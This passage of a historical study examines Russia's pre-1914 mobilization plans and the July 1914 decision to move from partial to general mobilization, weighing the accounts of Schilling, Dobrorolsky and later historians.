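| Odessa | Prepare to mobilize | Mobilize |
| Moscow | Leave out | Mobilize |
| Kazan | Leave out | Mobilize |

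Including Warsaw made military sense in 1912, because Russia was weakest there. The XIV and XIX Corps, in the south of the Warsaw district, were the core around which the Fourth and Fifth Armies would form once reinforcements arrived from Moscow and Kazan. The Third Army would advance from the Kiev district while the Fourth and Fifth cut through the Austrians from the west. If the Austrians seized the railway first, the reinforcements would have nowhere to get off their trains. Nikolai Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw district, concluded that Russia could not count on assembling the two armies there while the Austro-Hungarian army was on the frontier.

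Sukhomlinov's proposal therefore looks like an attempt to strengthen the screen along the frontier. It would have brought some of the units nearest the Austrians up to strength, but a general offensive would still have needed troops from the interior. The 1914 order, by contrast, called up the Moscow and Kazan districts, which supplied the reinforcements, but left out the district where many of those troops were supposed to assemble.

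The Warsaw district was left out for political reasons, because it also bordered Germany. Mobilizing only part of it, as Sukhomlinov wanted, might have limited the alarm in Berlin, but only if German observers noticed which corps were calling up men and believed that the others would not follow. In each year the planners had to choose between covering the Austrian frontier properly and staying away from the German one.

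The American historian Sean McMeekin, quoted by Tarasov, writes that Kokovtsov in 1912 and Dobrorolsky in 1914 both pointed out the same technical problem: mobilizing against Austria was impossible without Poland and the Warsaw railway junction. This is doubtful in Kokovtsov's case, because the plan he opposed did include part of the Warsaw district and his main objection was that Germany would fight. A technical objection might have led the staff to work on a better plan, but Kokovtsov's objection implied that even a well-prepared partial mobilization would be too dangerous to order.

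### What Sazonov and the generals learned

Sazonov's later actions suggest he concluded from the winter of 1912–13 that a government could use military measures as diplomatic signals and adjust their strength. He had seen Austria-Hungary reinforce Galicia and Russia keep its conscripts, and then both governments step back without fighting. He meant the partial mobilization he wanted in July 1914 as another such signal. In Tarasov's summary, Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* describes the main French and Russian decision-makers of that month as trying to protect peace through a show of strength, which fits this reading.

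If that was Sazonov's reasoning, the precedent was a poor one. The army could end the 1912 measure by sending the men home, and the measure did not interfere with a later general mobilization. Calling up four districts, however, would use reservists and trains that a general mobilization needed. Russia had never tested whether it could use a partial mobilization as a signal and then change course, because Kokovtsov's objection had stopped the one proposed in 1912.

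The generals had more reason to worry about being late, since a delay against Austria-Hungary could also ruin the plan against Germany. In December 1912 Austro-Hungarian reinforcements were one to two weeks closer to Galicia than Russian reinforcements from the interior. According to Menning, if war had broken out, the Russian staff would have had to withdraw the troops in the Kiev district to the river Sluch and those in the Warsaw district to the Western Bug, giving up ten Polish provinces. Any Russian force that then marched into East Prussia would have exposed its rear to the Austrians, so Russia could not have kept its promise to attack Germany around the fifteenth day of mobilization.

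After the crisis, staff officers went back through their intelligence and drew three conclusions about Austria-Hungary:

- Its mobilization system was flexible, so it could build up forces against Russia faster than its standard plans suggested.
- The three corps in Galicia would mobilize secretly before or at the start of any crisis, and Russian officers should count them even if Vienna did not announce it.
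- A war against Serbia would need six corps, or seven at most. A larger number would mean that Vienna was preparing for something bigger.

Each conclusion had some evidence behind it, but together they could easily produce a false alarm. Suppose that Vienna mobilized six corps against Serbia and did nothing in Galicia. A Russian officer following these rules would still add the three Galician corps, for a total of nine, which exceeded the limit of seven. He would then report a threat to Russia, although Vienna had mobilized exactly the force that the Russian staff thought necessary for a local war. In July 1914 staff officers did include the Galician corps in the total they compared with the limit.

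Austria-Hungary kept its mobilization measures from the public, but Russian agents reported many of them within days. In November 1912, Sukhomlinov told his fellow ministers that Agent No. 25 was highly credible because of his earlier reports. The agent was dead by July 1914. The staff still had his documents and the assumptions it had based on them, but it could no longer ask him whether the corps in Galicia were mobilizing.

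### The Period Preparatory to War

On 15 March 1913, as the crisis was ending, Nicholas approved the regulation on the Period Preparatory to War. Menning calls it a direct consequence of the events of late 1912. But according to Sergeev, a commission from several ministries had finished a draft by early May 1912, five months before the Balkan war began. Alexander Lukomsky, then head of the staff's mobilization department, chaired the commission. The general staff discussed the draft before it went to the Council of Ministers. The idea predated the crisis, which probably gave the government a reason to adopt the regulation.

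The regulation was meant to let the army and the civilian ministries use the period of diplomatic tension that, according to its preamble, always comes before a war. It also created Russia's first fixed procedure for declaring such a period. The procedure began with the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs.

According to Sergeev, the period could begin only if the three ministers agreed that war was inevitable, although the regulation's preamble referred only to tension. Taken literally, this condition would have made the regulation useless to a foreign minister who wanted to avoid war, because he could not have taken precautions until he had given up hope of peace. In July 1914 the government began the period while Sazonov was still negotiating, so ministers evidently did not apply the condition strictly.

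Once the period began, the army could recall officers from leave, and troops could guard railway bridges and military installations. These measures would have saved time in any mobilization, because officers would be present to receive reservists and the bridges needed to transport them would be protected. The regulation did not provide for a mass call-up of reservists, for assembling the army, or for moving large formations to the frontier, so Menning rejects the label "secret mobilization". His wording does not rule out smaller call-ups, however. A foreign observer who saw guards on the bridges and officers returning from leave could not be sure what would come next.

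The government's estimate included 50 million rubles for the western border, more than 20 million for the Far East, around 13 million for Turkestan and almost 12 million for the Caucasus. The total of about 95 million combined the expenses of the ministries of war, the navy, the interior, communications and finance. Civilian ministries, including Kokovtsov's own finance ministry, had therefore done a good deal of work on the regulation.

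### Why Russia prepared this step and not the other

Russia carried weaknesses from 1912 into 1914, and Menning puts first among them the lack of a workable mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. He attributes the failure to repair them to "various reasons" and does not separately explain why this one remained.

Lukomsky's commission had finished a draft of the regulation before the crisis, so the government only had to approve it. No comparable draft existed for a partial mobilization. The staff also expected Germany and Austria-Hungary to fight together, and the report about six German corps can only have strengthened that belief. In a later version of his memoirs, which Tarasov discusses, Dobrorolsky wrote that a war against both powers had seemed most likely because they were closely allied. He wrote this after such a war had happened, but the pre-war plans show the same expectation.

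The staff could have added an Austria-only version when it revised the war plan in September 1913. It formed the Eighth Army from part of the Third but, according to Menning, made no fundamental change to the mobilization schedule or to where troops were based in peacetime. The government was also working on the Great Programme to enlarge the army, which the Tsar approved in October 1913. The ministries took more than half a year to settle the details, and final approval came only on 7 July 1914.

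The rest of the explanation has to be inferred. The preparatory measures were easier to adopt because they could be carried out before the existing mobilization schedule began. An officer recalled from leave would be useful whether the army then marched against Austria-Hungary alone, against both Austria-Hungary and Germany, or not at all. A mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone, however, would have competed with the general mobilization for men and trains.

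It may also have mattered that Kokovtsov had persuaded the Tsar that a partial mobilization would bring war with Germany, because the generals then had little reason to spend months preparing one. The proposal was dropped for diplomatic reasons before anyone had to find out whether the army could carry it out. Had Nicholas insisted in 1912, the staff would have had to attempt it and would probably have discovered the difficulties then.

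The new regulation also gave Sazonov no way to pressure Austria-Hungary alone, because it treated the whole western border as one region.

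## From partial to general mobilization, 24 to 31 July 1914

Two participants, Baron Mavriky Schilling and Dobrorolsky, left the fullest records of how the Russian government decided in the last week of July. Schilling was close to Sazonov and ran his chancellery. He kept a diary of events at the foreign ministry, written at or near the time, and *Июльский кризис 1914 г.* (Pavlenko 2022) follows the crisis largely through it. Dobrorolsky worked in the general staff and handled the mobilization orders himself, but he wrote the memoir that Frantz summarized from memory seven years later.

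They disagree about when some of the main events happened.

| Event | Schilling's diary | Dobrorolsky's memoir |
|---|---|---|
| The Tsar's conference at Krasnoe Selo | Morning of 25 July | Apparently 5 p.m. on 24 July |
| Sazonov decides that a general war is coming | 29 and 30 July, after a German warning | 28 July |
| The Tsar agrees to general mobilization | After 3 p.m. on 30 July | By about 1 p.m. on 30 July |

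Schilling's dates are generally the safer ones, though only Dobrorolsky followed the orders as far as the telegraph office.

### 24 July: four districts in principle

The telegram from Belgrade about the ultimatum reached the foreign ministry on the morning of 24 July. At ten o'clock the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Count Szápáry, brought Sazonov the official text. "This is a European war," Sazonov said when he heard the news, and he telephoned the Tsar at once. Schilling recorded only one reply from Nicholas, that it was outrageous.

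In an urgent session that day, the Council of Ministers approved three proposals from Sazonov. Russia would join the other powers in asking Vienna to give Serbia more time. It would advise the Serbs to pull their forces back rather than fight the Austro-Hungarian army, and to ask the powers to judge the dispute. It would mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts, together with the Black Sea and Baltic fleets. The ministers also agreed to withdraw as much of the state's money on deposit as they could, as a precaution against a wider war.

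They insisted that any military preparations be clearly directed at Austria-Hungary alone, so that nobody could take them for an unfriendly act against Germany. Including the Baltic Fleet is hard to reconcile with this aim, because Germany had a long Baltic coast and Austria-Hungary had none.

Sazonov had sided with Kokovtsov against a partial mobilization in 1912, but now he proposed a similar one himself. He knew the political risks, but he had probably not heard the military objection. Dobrorolsky wrote that Yanushkevich, his chief, told him on 24 July to report with the material for a partial mobilization, and that he warned Yanushkevich against it then. According to Frantz, the warning seems to have had no effect at first. If Yanushkevich passed it on to the ministers that day, it did not change their decision.

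The ministers therefore approved a partial mobilization as though the army could carry it out on request. McMeekin, whom Tarasov quotes, blames Yanushkevich for this and writes that his mistake, "if it was one", set off the chain of events that led to the world war. That judgment may be too hard on a man so new to his post, but he was the only person who had heard Dobrorolsky's warning and also had direct access to the Tsar.

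That evening the German ambassador, Count Friedrich von Pourtalès, called on Sazonov to defend Austria-Hungary's case. Sazonov complained that Vienna had left the other governments too little time to respond. The French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, was calmer. He did not believe Germany would firmly support Vienna, and thought President Poincaré could continue his tour of Scandinavia.

### 25 to 27 July: the Period Preparatory to War

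On the morning of 25 July Nicholas met his ministers at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp outside the capital. They could announce the partial mobilization immediately or wait and prepare for it. They chose to wait and, according to Schilling, to take every preparatory measure that would speed up mobilization if it became necessary.

Frantz thought that Dobrorolsky placed this conference on the 24th, but he inferred the date from the order of the narrative. Nicholas's telegram to Wilhelm II at 1.20 a.m. on 30 July supports the later date, because it said that the Russian military measures then in force had been decided five days earlier.

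The government began the Period Preparatory to War on 26 July. Because the regulation treated the western border as a whole, the measures covered the German frontier as well as the Austrian one. Russia's first military step in the crisis therefore lacked the restriction to Austria that the ministers had insisted on two days earlier.

German observers noticed the activity and overestimated it. At about nine in the evening on 26 July, Pourtalès protested to Sazonov about reports among the foreign military attachés that several Russian corps were on their way to the western border under a mobilization order. The historians Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, whose work Tarasov discusses, found no orders to move units to the border on 24 and 25 July and no such movements by rail. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg*, a collection of documents published in Berlin in 1919, separates what was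 reported from what happened. For 26 July it lists the reports received by ten in the evening, the conclusions the Germans drew from them, the German countermeasures, and finally what had actually happened in Russia.

Sazonov spent these days negotiating. On 26 July he had what he called a long and friendly conversation with Szápáry, which he described in a telegram to his ambassador in Vienna, printed in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914). He went through the ten demands on Serbia. The first two would require Serbia to change its laws on the press and on associations, and he feared that the fourth and fifth might provoke terrorist attacks on the Serbian royal family and the prime minister. He thought the rest could be settled with changes of detail, if Austria-Hungary could prove its accusations, and he suggested that he and Szápáry redraft the note together.

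Sazonov was less accommodating elsewhere, telling the Russian ambassador in Rome on the same day to make clear that Russia could not possibly avoid helping Serbia. Also that day, the acting Russian consul in Prague telegraphed that mobilization had been ordered there. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had already told the German ambassador in London that Austro-Hungarian mobilization must lead to Russian mobilization. He proposed that Germany, France, Italy and Britain refrain from mobilizing and offer to mediate. His plan assumed that Austria-Hungary and Russia could face each other with mobilized armies while the other powers negotiated, and Sazonov wanted much the same from a partial mobilization.

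### The staff's opposition hardens

Dobrorolsky described 25 to 27 July as days of torment for the optimists, among whom he counted Sazonov, the foreign minister. He thought only optimism could explain why Sazonov kept recommending partial mobilization to the Tsar at Peterhof and defending its benefits.

Yanushkevich had meanwhile changed his mind. According to Dobrorolsky, he finally grasped how dangerous a partial mobilization would be but could not persuade the Tsar when he reported to him. If so, Nicholas was hearing from his foreign minister that the measure would help keep the peace, and from his chief of the general staff that it would damage the army. He heard them separately and preferred the foreign minister's advice, which also suited his own wish to avoid war.

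The date when Yanushkevich turned against partial mobilization is uncertain. Dobrorolsky seems to place it as early as the evening after the Krasnoe Selo conference and credits the staff's discussions, in which he had spoken first. But Danilov, the quartermaster-general, was in the Caucasus when the ultimatum arrived and returned around 26 July. He also opposed partial mobilization and had far more authority than Dobrorolsky on the war plan. Yanushkevich, who was new to his job as chief, could overlook one subordinate's warning more easily than the united opinion of the two officers who knew the plans best. The staff's practical response came only on 28 July, after Danilov had returned.

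### 28 July: two orders

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. According to Dobrorolsky, Sazonov then told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that Russia should not delay mobilizing its army any longer.

Sazonov's diplomacy that day was more cautious. He telegraphed Berlin that Russia would announce the mobilization of the four districts the next day and had no aggressive intentions towards Germany. He may have lost hope of peace and still wanted to try the milder measure first. Dobrorolsky may also have dated Sazonov's change of heart a day too early, since Schilling's diary shows Sazonov reaching firm conclusions about Germany only on the 29th.

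In the evening the staff prepared two orders for the Tsar to sign, one for general mobilization and one for partial mobilization. Nicholas could formally choose either, and the government could act as soon as he decided. Only the general order had a complete mobilization schedule behind it, although the two looked equally ready. By this time the generals had told him they wanted general mobilization.

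### 29 July: the general order and the German warning

Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm II at one in the morning on 29 July, according to Historia.ro's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*. The two emperors were cousins who wrote to each other in English and signed themselves Willy and Nicky. Nicholas called the Austro-Hungarian attack "an ignoble war" against a weak country. He expected to be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me" and driven to extreme measures that would lead to war, and he asked Wilhelm to stop his allies from going too far.

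Wilhelm sent a telegram forty-five minutes later that crossed with Nicholas's. "I am exerting my utmost influence to induce the Austrians to deal straightly," he wrote (reprinted in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*).

Some hours after writing that he dreaded extreme measures, Nicholas signed the telegram ordering general mobilization. In the morning Yanushkevich gave the signed telegram to Dobrorolsky, with 30 July set as the first day of mobilization. It is unclear exactly what Yanushkevich said to get the signature. Nicholas may have thought of the order as a precaution, to be ready if he needed it, but the staff treated it as an order to be sent, and Dobrorolsky set out to collect the signatures of three ministers.

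The officer who brought the mobilization order found the interior minister, Maklakov, praying fervently in his study. Grigorovich, the navy minister, could hardly believe what he was reading and said that the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany. Tarasov notes that the historian Dominic Lieven uses both scenes to show how hard the Russian leaders found the decision. The scenes also show that a minister could learn that Russia was about to mobilize against Germany when an officer arrived with the order for him to sign. Sazonov may have been in a similar position, since it is doubtful whether he had to sign at all.

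Yanushkevich also telegraphed Warsaw on 29 July that the next day would be announced as the first day of general mobilization, and that the formal order would follow. Frantz assumes that the other districts received the same notice. He sees nothing improper in it, since the Tsar had signed the order and the staff wanted to give the troops some warning, but he still calls it a dangerous step. On 30 July, after the Tsar had cancelled the order, General Scheidemann began to mobilize his II Corps in Grodno, near the East Prussian border. Frantz suspects that he was acting on the advance notice.

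Pourtalès, meanwhile, visited Sazonov twice. On the first visit he brought what he called pleasant news. Germany would keep trying to persuade Vienna to make concessions, provided that Russia kept this strictly secret so that Germany and Austria-Hungary would not appear to disagree. He also urged Russia not to mobilize prematurely, which would make Berlin's efforts harder. Sazonov discussed this with his closest officials and decided not to believe it. He suspected that Germany wanted to put Russia off its guard, delay Russian mobilization and use the time to prepare. He also thought Germany might have lost much of its influence in Vienna.

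On the second visit the ambassador read out a telegram from the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann Hollweg wrote that if Russia continued its military preparations, even without mobilizing, Germany would feel obliged to mobilize and would then attack immediately.

In Schilling's version, Sazonov replied, "Now I have no more doubts about the real reasons for Austria's intransigence." Pourtalès jumped up and protested against the insult. Sazonov said drily that Germany still had the chance to prove him wrong, and they parted coldly. The Bavarian envoy in St. Petersburg instead reported a friendly exchange between the two men about the chancellor's declaration, in a telegram of seven that evening printed in Dirr (1925), *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. Schilling had the better source, as he worked next to Sazonov, while the Bavarian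 was probably repeating what the German embassy had told him. The envoy may also have been thinking of the earlier, more pleasant visit.

The warning weakened the case for a partial mobilization. Sazonov had assumed that Germany would tolerate Russian measures plainly aimed at Austria-Hungary, but Bethmann Hollweg was now threatening to attack if Russia even continued the Period Preparatory to War. If he meant it, not mobilizing the Warsaw and Vilna districts would make Russia no safer, and the northern half of its army would be unmobilized when Germany attacked. Sazonov could still have asked the Tsar to stop all preparations, as Germany wanted. But Austria-Hungary bombarded Belgrade that same day, which *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (Herwig, 2011) treats as the start of hostilities, and stopping then would have meant abandoning Serbia.

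Nicholas telephoned Sazonov shortly after Pourtalès had left. He said that Wilhelm had begged him not to let things come to war and had promised to work for a satisfactory understanding with Austria-Hungary. He must have been referring to the telegram Wilhelm had sent in the night. Sazonov said he doubted that Wilhelm was sincere, and described the threat he had just heard. The Tsar promised to ask for an explanation and gave Sazonov permission to speak to Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich at once.

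McMeekin writes that the Tsar signed the general mobilization order on the night of 29 July, on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. But Dobrorolsky had been carrying the signed telegram around the city since the morning, so the Tsar must have signed it earlier. Most likely, he signed in the morning, and in the evening his advisers, now with Sazonov's support, told him to let the order go out.

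The embassies knew none of this. The Bavarian envoy reported at seven o'clock that Russia would order mobilization against Austria that evening, on the grounds that Austria-Hungary had called up too many troops for a war with Serbia alone. He added that, according to the German embassy, Russia was also making preliminary preparations towards the German frontier, and that Sazonov repeatedly denied any warlike intention.

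### The evening of 29 July: the Tsar changes the order

At 8.20 p.m. Nicholas kept his promise to Sazonov. He thanked Wilhelm for a "conciliatory and friendly" telegram and asked him to explain why the official message delivered by the German ambassador had a very different tone. He also suggested submitting the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia to the international court at The Hague. Wilhelm did not take up this suggestion in his later telegrams. The German Foreign Office left Nicholas's telegram out when it published the exchange. After the Russian government printed it in January 1915, the Foreign Office said it had thought the telegram too unimportant to include.

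By half past nine Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office, and everything was ready to send the general mobilization order across the empire. Then Yanushkevich telephoned and told him not to send it, because the Tsar had ordered a partial mobilization instead.

A second telegram from Wilhelm, sent at half past six, was probably the immediate cause. He suggested that Russia could remain a spectator of the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and warned that threatening military measures would bring on the disaster that he and the tsar both wanted to avoid and make it harder for him to mediate. The telegram seems to have reached Peterhof at about the time of the call, though Dobrorolsky gave the hour of the call from memory.

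The best evidence that Nicholas understood the generals' advice and overruled it is a message from him that Yanushkevich passed on when Dobrorolsky returned to headquarters, openly upset. In it, the Tsar said that the military men had done everything in their power to bring about a general mobilization, but that he had decided against it and took full responsibility for the partial one. He could also have sent neither order, but Sazonov had already announced the partial mobilization to Berlin, and Vienna had made no concession that would have justified withdrawing it.

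The partial order went out at around midnight. The speed suggests that its paperwork was complete, since Dobrorolsky had needed most of the day to collect signatures for the general order. Drafting both orders on 28 July had at least made it possible to switch within a few hours. The switch also caused little disruption, because no district had yet received the formal order for general mobilization.

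A rumour later spread that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich had deceived the Tsar by letting the general mobilization go ahead that night. Dobrorolsky firmly denied it, and the advance notice to Warsaw explains some of the activity that might have started it. The French also received confusing information. Late in the evening, an official from Sazonov's ministry told Paléologue, the French ambassador, about the thirteen corps meant for use against Austria-Hungary, but also about a general mobilization that would begin in secret. When the startled ambassador asked about a partial mobilization, the official gave him the senior officers' reasons for ruling it out. By the night of 29 July, Sazonov's staff knew the military objection well enough to explain it to an ally.

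At 1.20 a.m. Nicholas sent Wilhelm the telegram about the measures decided five days earlier. He said they were a defensive response to Austria-Hungary's preparations and that he hoped they would not interfere with Wilhelm's mediation. He may have meant to reassure Wilhelm, but a reader in Berlin could just as easily conclude that Russia had been mobilizing for five days while its emperor asked for help.

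### 30 July: the arguments put to the Tsar

A few hours after partial mobilization began, the men who had to carry it out tried to have it replaced. On the morning of 30 July, Sazonov spoke to Sukhomlinov, Yanushkevich and the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, who had no formal part in military decisions. The overnight news had convinced all of them that Russia must prepare for a serious war without delay, and they agreed to telephone the Tsar.

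Yanushkevich called Nicholas and asked permission to make the partial mobilization general and replace the orders already sent out. Nicholas refused firmly and said he was ending the conversation. Yanushkevich just managed to say that Sazonov, the foreign minister, was beside him and asked to speak. After a silence the Tsar agreed to listen, and Sazonov asked for an audience that day. Nicholas told him to come at three o'clock, when he was due to see General Ilya Tatishchev, whom he planned to send to Wilhelm.

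Yanushkevich's argument had already failed several times, so Sazonov had to make the case differently. Dobrorolsky wrote that Yanushkevich had persuaded Sazonov to explain the political danger of a partial mobilization. It would allow Wilhelm to extract a promise of neutrality from the French government, then declare war while Russia was unready, stuck halfway through its partial mobilization. Frantz reports this argument without saying how Germany was supposed to win over France. It looks far-fetched, since Poincaré had been in St. Petersburg a week before to reaffirm the alliance. But it would still have worried a foreign minister, whose job was to keep Russia from having to fight Germany alone.

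Sazonov met Paléologue and had lunch with Krivoshein and Schilling at the restaurant Donon before going to Peterhof. Over lunch, the three men discussed the need to insist on a general mobilization as soon as possible, because war with Germany was plainly close and anything less would lead to "certain catastrophe". None of them was a soldier, but the general staff's view had become the common opinion of the people around Sazonov.

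The audience lasted about an hour. According to Pavlenko's reading of the diary, both Sazonov and Tatishchev told the Tsar that war had become inevitable. Germany could easily have brought its ally to reason, they said, and would not have rejected every conciliatory proposal unless it wanted war. Sazonov then argued that it was better to prepare carefully than to hold back for fear of giving Germany a pretext and be taken by surprise.

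On this argument, Nicholas had to choose between preparing for an inevitable war and failing to prepare for it, and partial mobilization would leave Russia unprepared rather than offer a middle course. The argument depends entirely on the claim that Germany had already decided to fight. Bethmann Hollweg's warning and Vienna's refusal to negotiate suggested this but fell well short of proving it. If peace was still possible, general mobilization could destroy that chance. Schilling, who heard about the audience from Sazonov, wrote that Nicholas resisted for a long time because he clearly understood that the measure might hasten the outcome he wanted to avoid. He was horrified by the thought of war and felt that the responsibility was his alone.

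Nicholas II finally agreed that the greatest danger was failing to prepare in time for an apparently inevitable war, and he gave permission to begin general mobilization at once. The generals had recommended this for days, and he had overruled them the night before. This time Sazonov, who had been the chief advocate of partial mobilization, told him in person that it had to be abandoned.

Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the news. In Dobrorolsky's version, he said, "Give your orders, General," and then advised him to disappear for the rest of the day. In another version, he told him that he could now smash his telephone. Either way, they were afraid that the Tsar would call again and change his mind, as he had the previous evening.

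Dobrorolsky put this call at about one in the afternoon. That cannot be right if the Tsar gave his consent during an audience that began at three, and Nicholas's diary confirms that he received Sazonov and Tatishchev after lunch. He probably consented at about four o'clock. The general mobilization order left the telegraph office a few minutes after six, some eighteen hours after the partial one. Histories that date the Tsar's decision to 31 July seem to have used the date of the first day of mobilization, which was the day after the order.

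### 31 July and 1 August: Germany's answer

On the morning of 31 July, people in Russian towns found red notices in the streets calling up the reservists. Pourtalès hurried to the foreign ministry, where Sazonov told him that the mobilization was only a precaution against the unyielding attitude of Berlin and Vienna. Sazonov said that Russia would do nothing irreversible, and that peace was still possible if Germany used its influence on Vienna in time. Pourtalès told him openly that Berlin would take the mobilization very badly.

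Nicholas also assured Wilhelm that his troops would take no provocative action as long as the talks with Austria-Hungary about Serbia continued. Pavlenko dates this telegram to 30 July, but it is dated 31 July in the published exchange, when the mobilization was already public. In the same message Nicholas wrote that it was "technically impossible to stop our military preparations". Two evenings earlier he had stopped a general mobilization with a telephone call, but that order was still at the telegraph office. By 31 July every district had its instructions and the first reservists were on their way.

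In his statement of 2 August, reproduced by Vancouver Island University, Sazonov said that Pourtalès had asked on what conditions Russia would suspend its military preparations. He said Russia had offered to do so if Austria-Hungary acknowledged that its dispute with Serbia had become a European question and dropped the demands that infringed Serbia's sovereignty. Germany replied that Austria-Hungary could not accept this. In Sazonov's account, the offer came after the partial mobilization and before the general one, and Russia extended its military measures because such proposals had failed.

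Germany proclaimed a state of emergency on 31 July and demanded that Russia suspend its military measures by noon on 1 August. If Russia refused, Germany would mobilize. As Sazonov described it, the ultimatum did not explicitly threaten war, but Bethmann Hollweg had explained on 29 July that a German attack would directly follow German mobilization. The demand also covered all of Russia's measures against Austria-Hungary, so a return to partial mobilization would not have satisfied it.

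On 1 August Nicholas asked Wilhelm for the same guarantee he had given Wilhelm, that mobilization did not mean war. Wilhelm answered that he had shown the Russian government the only way to avoid war and was still waiting for a clear reply. He said he could not discuss the Tsar's telegram until he had one, and he asked Nicholas to keep Russian troops from crossing the German frontier.

Pourtalès came to see Sazonov for the last time that day. He asked three times whether Russia would cancel its mobilization, and each time Sazonov said it would not, but that Russia was willing to go on negotiating. The ambassador then handed him the declaration of war. The embassy had prepared two versions of the note and combined them by mistake, so the document contained both. Pourtalès wept and embraced Sazonov, saying he had never thought he would leave St. Petersburg in such circumstances.

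## Could a partial mobilization have been carried out?

Participants and historians have given three different reasons why Russia could not mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone in July 1914:

- The army could not carry out such a mobilization, because nobody had prepared one.
- The army could carry it out, but a general mobilization might have to follow, and that would then break down.
- It would have achieved nothing, because Germany would have fought whatever Russia did.

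Many accounts fail to separate three claims that need different evidence and lead to different conclusions. If the army could not obey the order at all, Sazonov based his diplomacy on a mistake that the general staff should have corrected on 24 July. If the order only endangered a later general mobilization, it was a gamble that Germany would stay out, and a government that badly wanted peace might sensibly have taken it. If Germany was going to fight anyway, the missing plan hardly mattered, since even a perfect one would not have kept the peace.

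### Dobrorolsky's two accounts

Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section, published two accounts of what the army could do. The first appeared in Belgrade in 1921. He then argued against continuing the fight with the Bolsheviks and wrote for a pro-Soviet journal in Berlin, which, according to Tarasov, isolated him among the émigrés. He moved to the Soviet Union in 1925, and his book on the mobilization, with a new version of his recollections, came out in Moscow in 1929.

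In the 1929 book he wrote that it had been technically possible to mobilize the four districts without delay, but that having to order a general mobilization afterwards could have led to a logistical catastrophe. He had sounded more negative in 1921, when he stressed that the staff would have had to improvise a whole new deployment. But according to Frantz's summary in *Die russische Mobilmachung*, even then he expected disastrous consequences only if a general mobilization became necessary a few days later. He does not seem to have claimed in either account that the four districts could not call up their men.

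Dobrorolsky's two accounts are consistent if he was thinking of concentration in 1921 and of mobilization in 1929. Local offices could summon reservists and horses, and Kiev county had a separate table for a partial mobilization. But the staff lacked a timetable for moving the mobilized units to the Austrian frontier without using the Warsaw district. On this reading, Russia could have brought regiments to war strength in their garrisons within days, which might have been enough to threaten Austria-Hungary but not to fight it. Dobrorolsky himself may not have distinguished so clearly between mobilization and concentration.

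He had less need in Moscow than in Belgrade to defend the Tsar's government and its general mobilization, so his admission that the districts could have mobilized is fairly credible, even fifteen years after the event. He told readers in both places that a later general mobilization would have suffered, which makes that claim more credible.

### "Already decided"

Historians have quoted one sentence of the 1921 memoir more than any other. It describes the war as *predreshena*, settled in advance, after the ministers' decisions of 24 and 25 July, and so bears on whether the choice of mobilization mattered at all. The German edition of 1922 translated this as "beschlossene Sache" and the French edition of 1923 as "chose décidée". In English, Sean McMeekin later wrote "already a settled matter" and Christopher Clark "already a decided thing". Tarasov, who traced these versions, thinks the context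 even allows the opposite meaning, that Germany had settled the question and Russia was slow to respond.

Historians have continued to use the English wording. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about who was responsible for the war, with a long essay by the historian Marc Trachtenberg and replies by Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker. Trachtenberg quotes Dobrorolsky in Clark's version and calls the view perhaps too extreme, without knowing that the translation had made it more extreme. McMeekin relies on the sentence more heavily, using it to argue that the diplomacy after 25 July did not matter. If Dobrorolsky meant only that he had felt war coming, the sentence is evidence of one officer's mood, as he remembered it after the war.

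Clark also uses the sentence, but more cautiously. He argues that the decision for partial mobilization made it hard, though not impossible, for the leaders to imagine an alternative to war. Dominic Lieven concludes from the same memoir that diplomats could still decide Europe's fate for several more days. Recent Russian historians have also used it to show how much the government hesitated. These readings are compatible for 25 July but differ over 29 and 30 July, because Lieven's leaves more room for the Tsar to have chosen differently.

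Another remark by Dobrorolsky supports Lieven. In the French version of the memoir, which Trachtenberg cites, he wrote that Russia could have avoided war at that time if men like Obruchev, the planner of the 1890s, or the reforming war minister Dmitry Milyutin had been in charge of the army. He could hardly have thought this if he believed the outcome was settled by 25 July.

### Whether the four districts could have mobilized

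McMeekin takes the technical objection furthest. He argues that Russia could not mobilize against Austria-Hungary without the Warsaw railway junction, and that the plan was plainly unrealistic and misled Russia's leaders. He also argues that preparing for it provoked Germany into declaring war. In his later book, he calls partial mobilization a diplomatic trick to show France, and above all Britain, that Russia was giving Germany no pretext. On this view, Nicholas never had a middle course, and Russia decided on a European war on 29 July.

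McMeekin has a good geographical argument, because several of the corps meant for the Austrian front were based in the Warsaw district or due to assemble there. Menning also thinks Russia had no workable mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. But he seems to be asking whether the army could have used a partial mobilization in a campaign, a stricter test than whether the districts could have called up their men.

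It is harder to accept that the partial mobilization was a trick. On the evening of 29 July, Nicholas went against his generals' advice, stopped a general mobilization order that was ready to be sent, and had the partial order sent instead. He had little reason to do this if the partial mobilization was only for show. Sazonov's own officials knew of the staff's objection by that night, so he might have come to see the measure as a useful pretence, but he had announced it to Berlin the day before. McMeekin also relies on Dobrorolsky for the claim that the army could not carry out a partial mobilization, and in 1929 Dobrorolsky wrote that the four districts could have mobilized.

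The army could therefore probably have carried out the call-up. It is much less certain that it could then have assembled a force able to fight in Galicia. Officers would have had to write the timetable to find out, and they had no time to do so before the general order replaced the partial one.

### The damage to a later general mobilization

The claim that a partial mobilization would have spoiled a general one has better support. Frantz disagreed with Dobrorolsky on almost every political question, but he too thought a partial mobilization would have destroyed the readiness of the whole army. The claim also follows from how the districts shared reservists and railways.

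The amount of damage is much harder to establish. The partial order was in force for only about eighteen hours. The Kiev county timetable gave even nearby reservists more than a day to report. If other offices allowed as much time, the general order overtook the partial one before most of the men had reached their assembly points. The switch on 30 July was therefore a very mild test of changing plans. A switch after five days, with men already in the wrong units and trains on the move, could have done far more damage.

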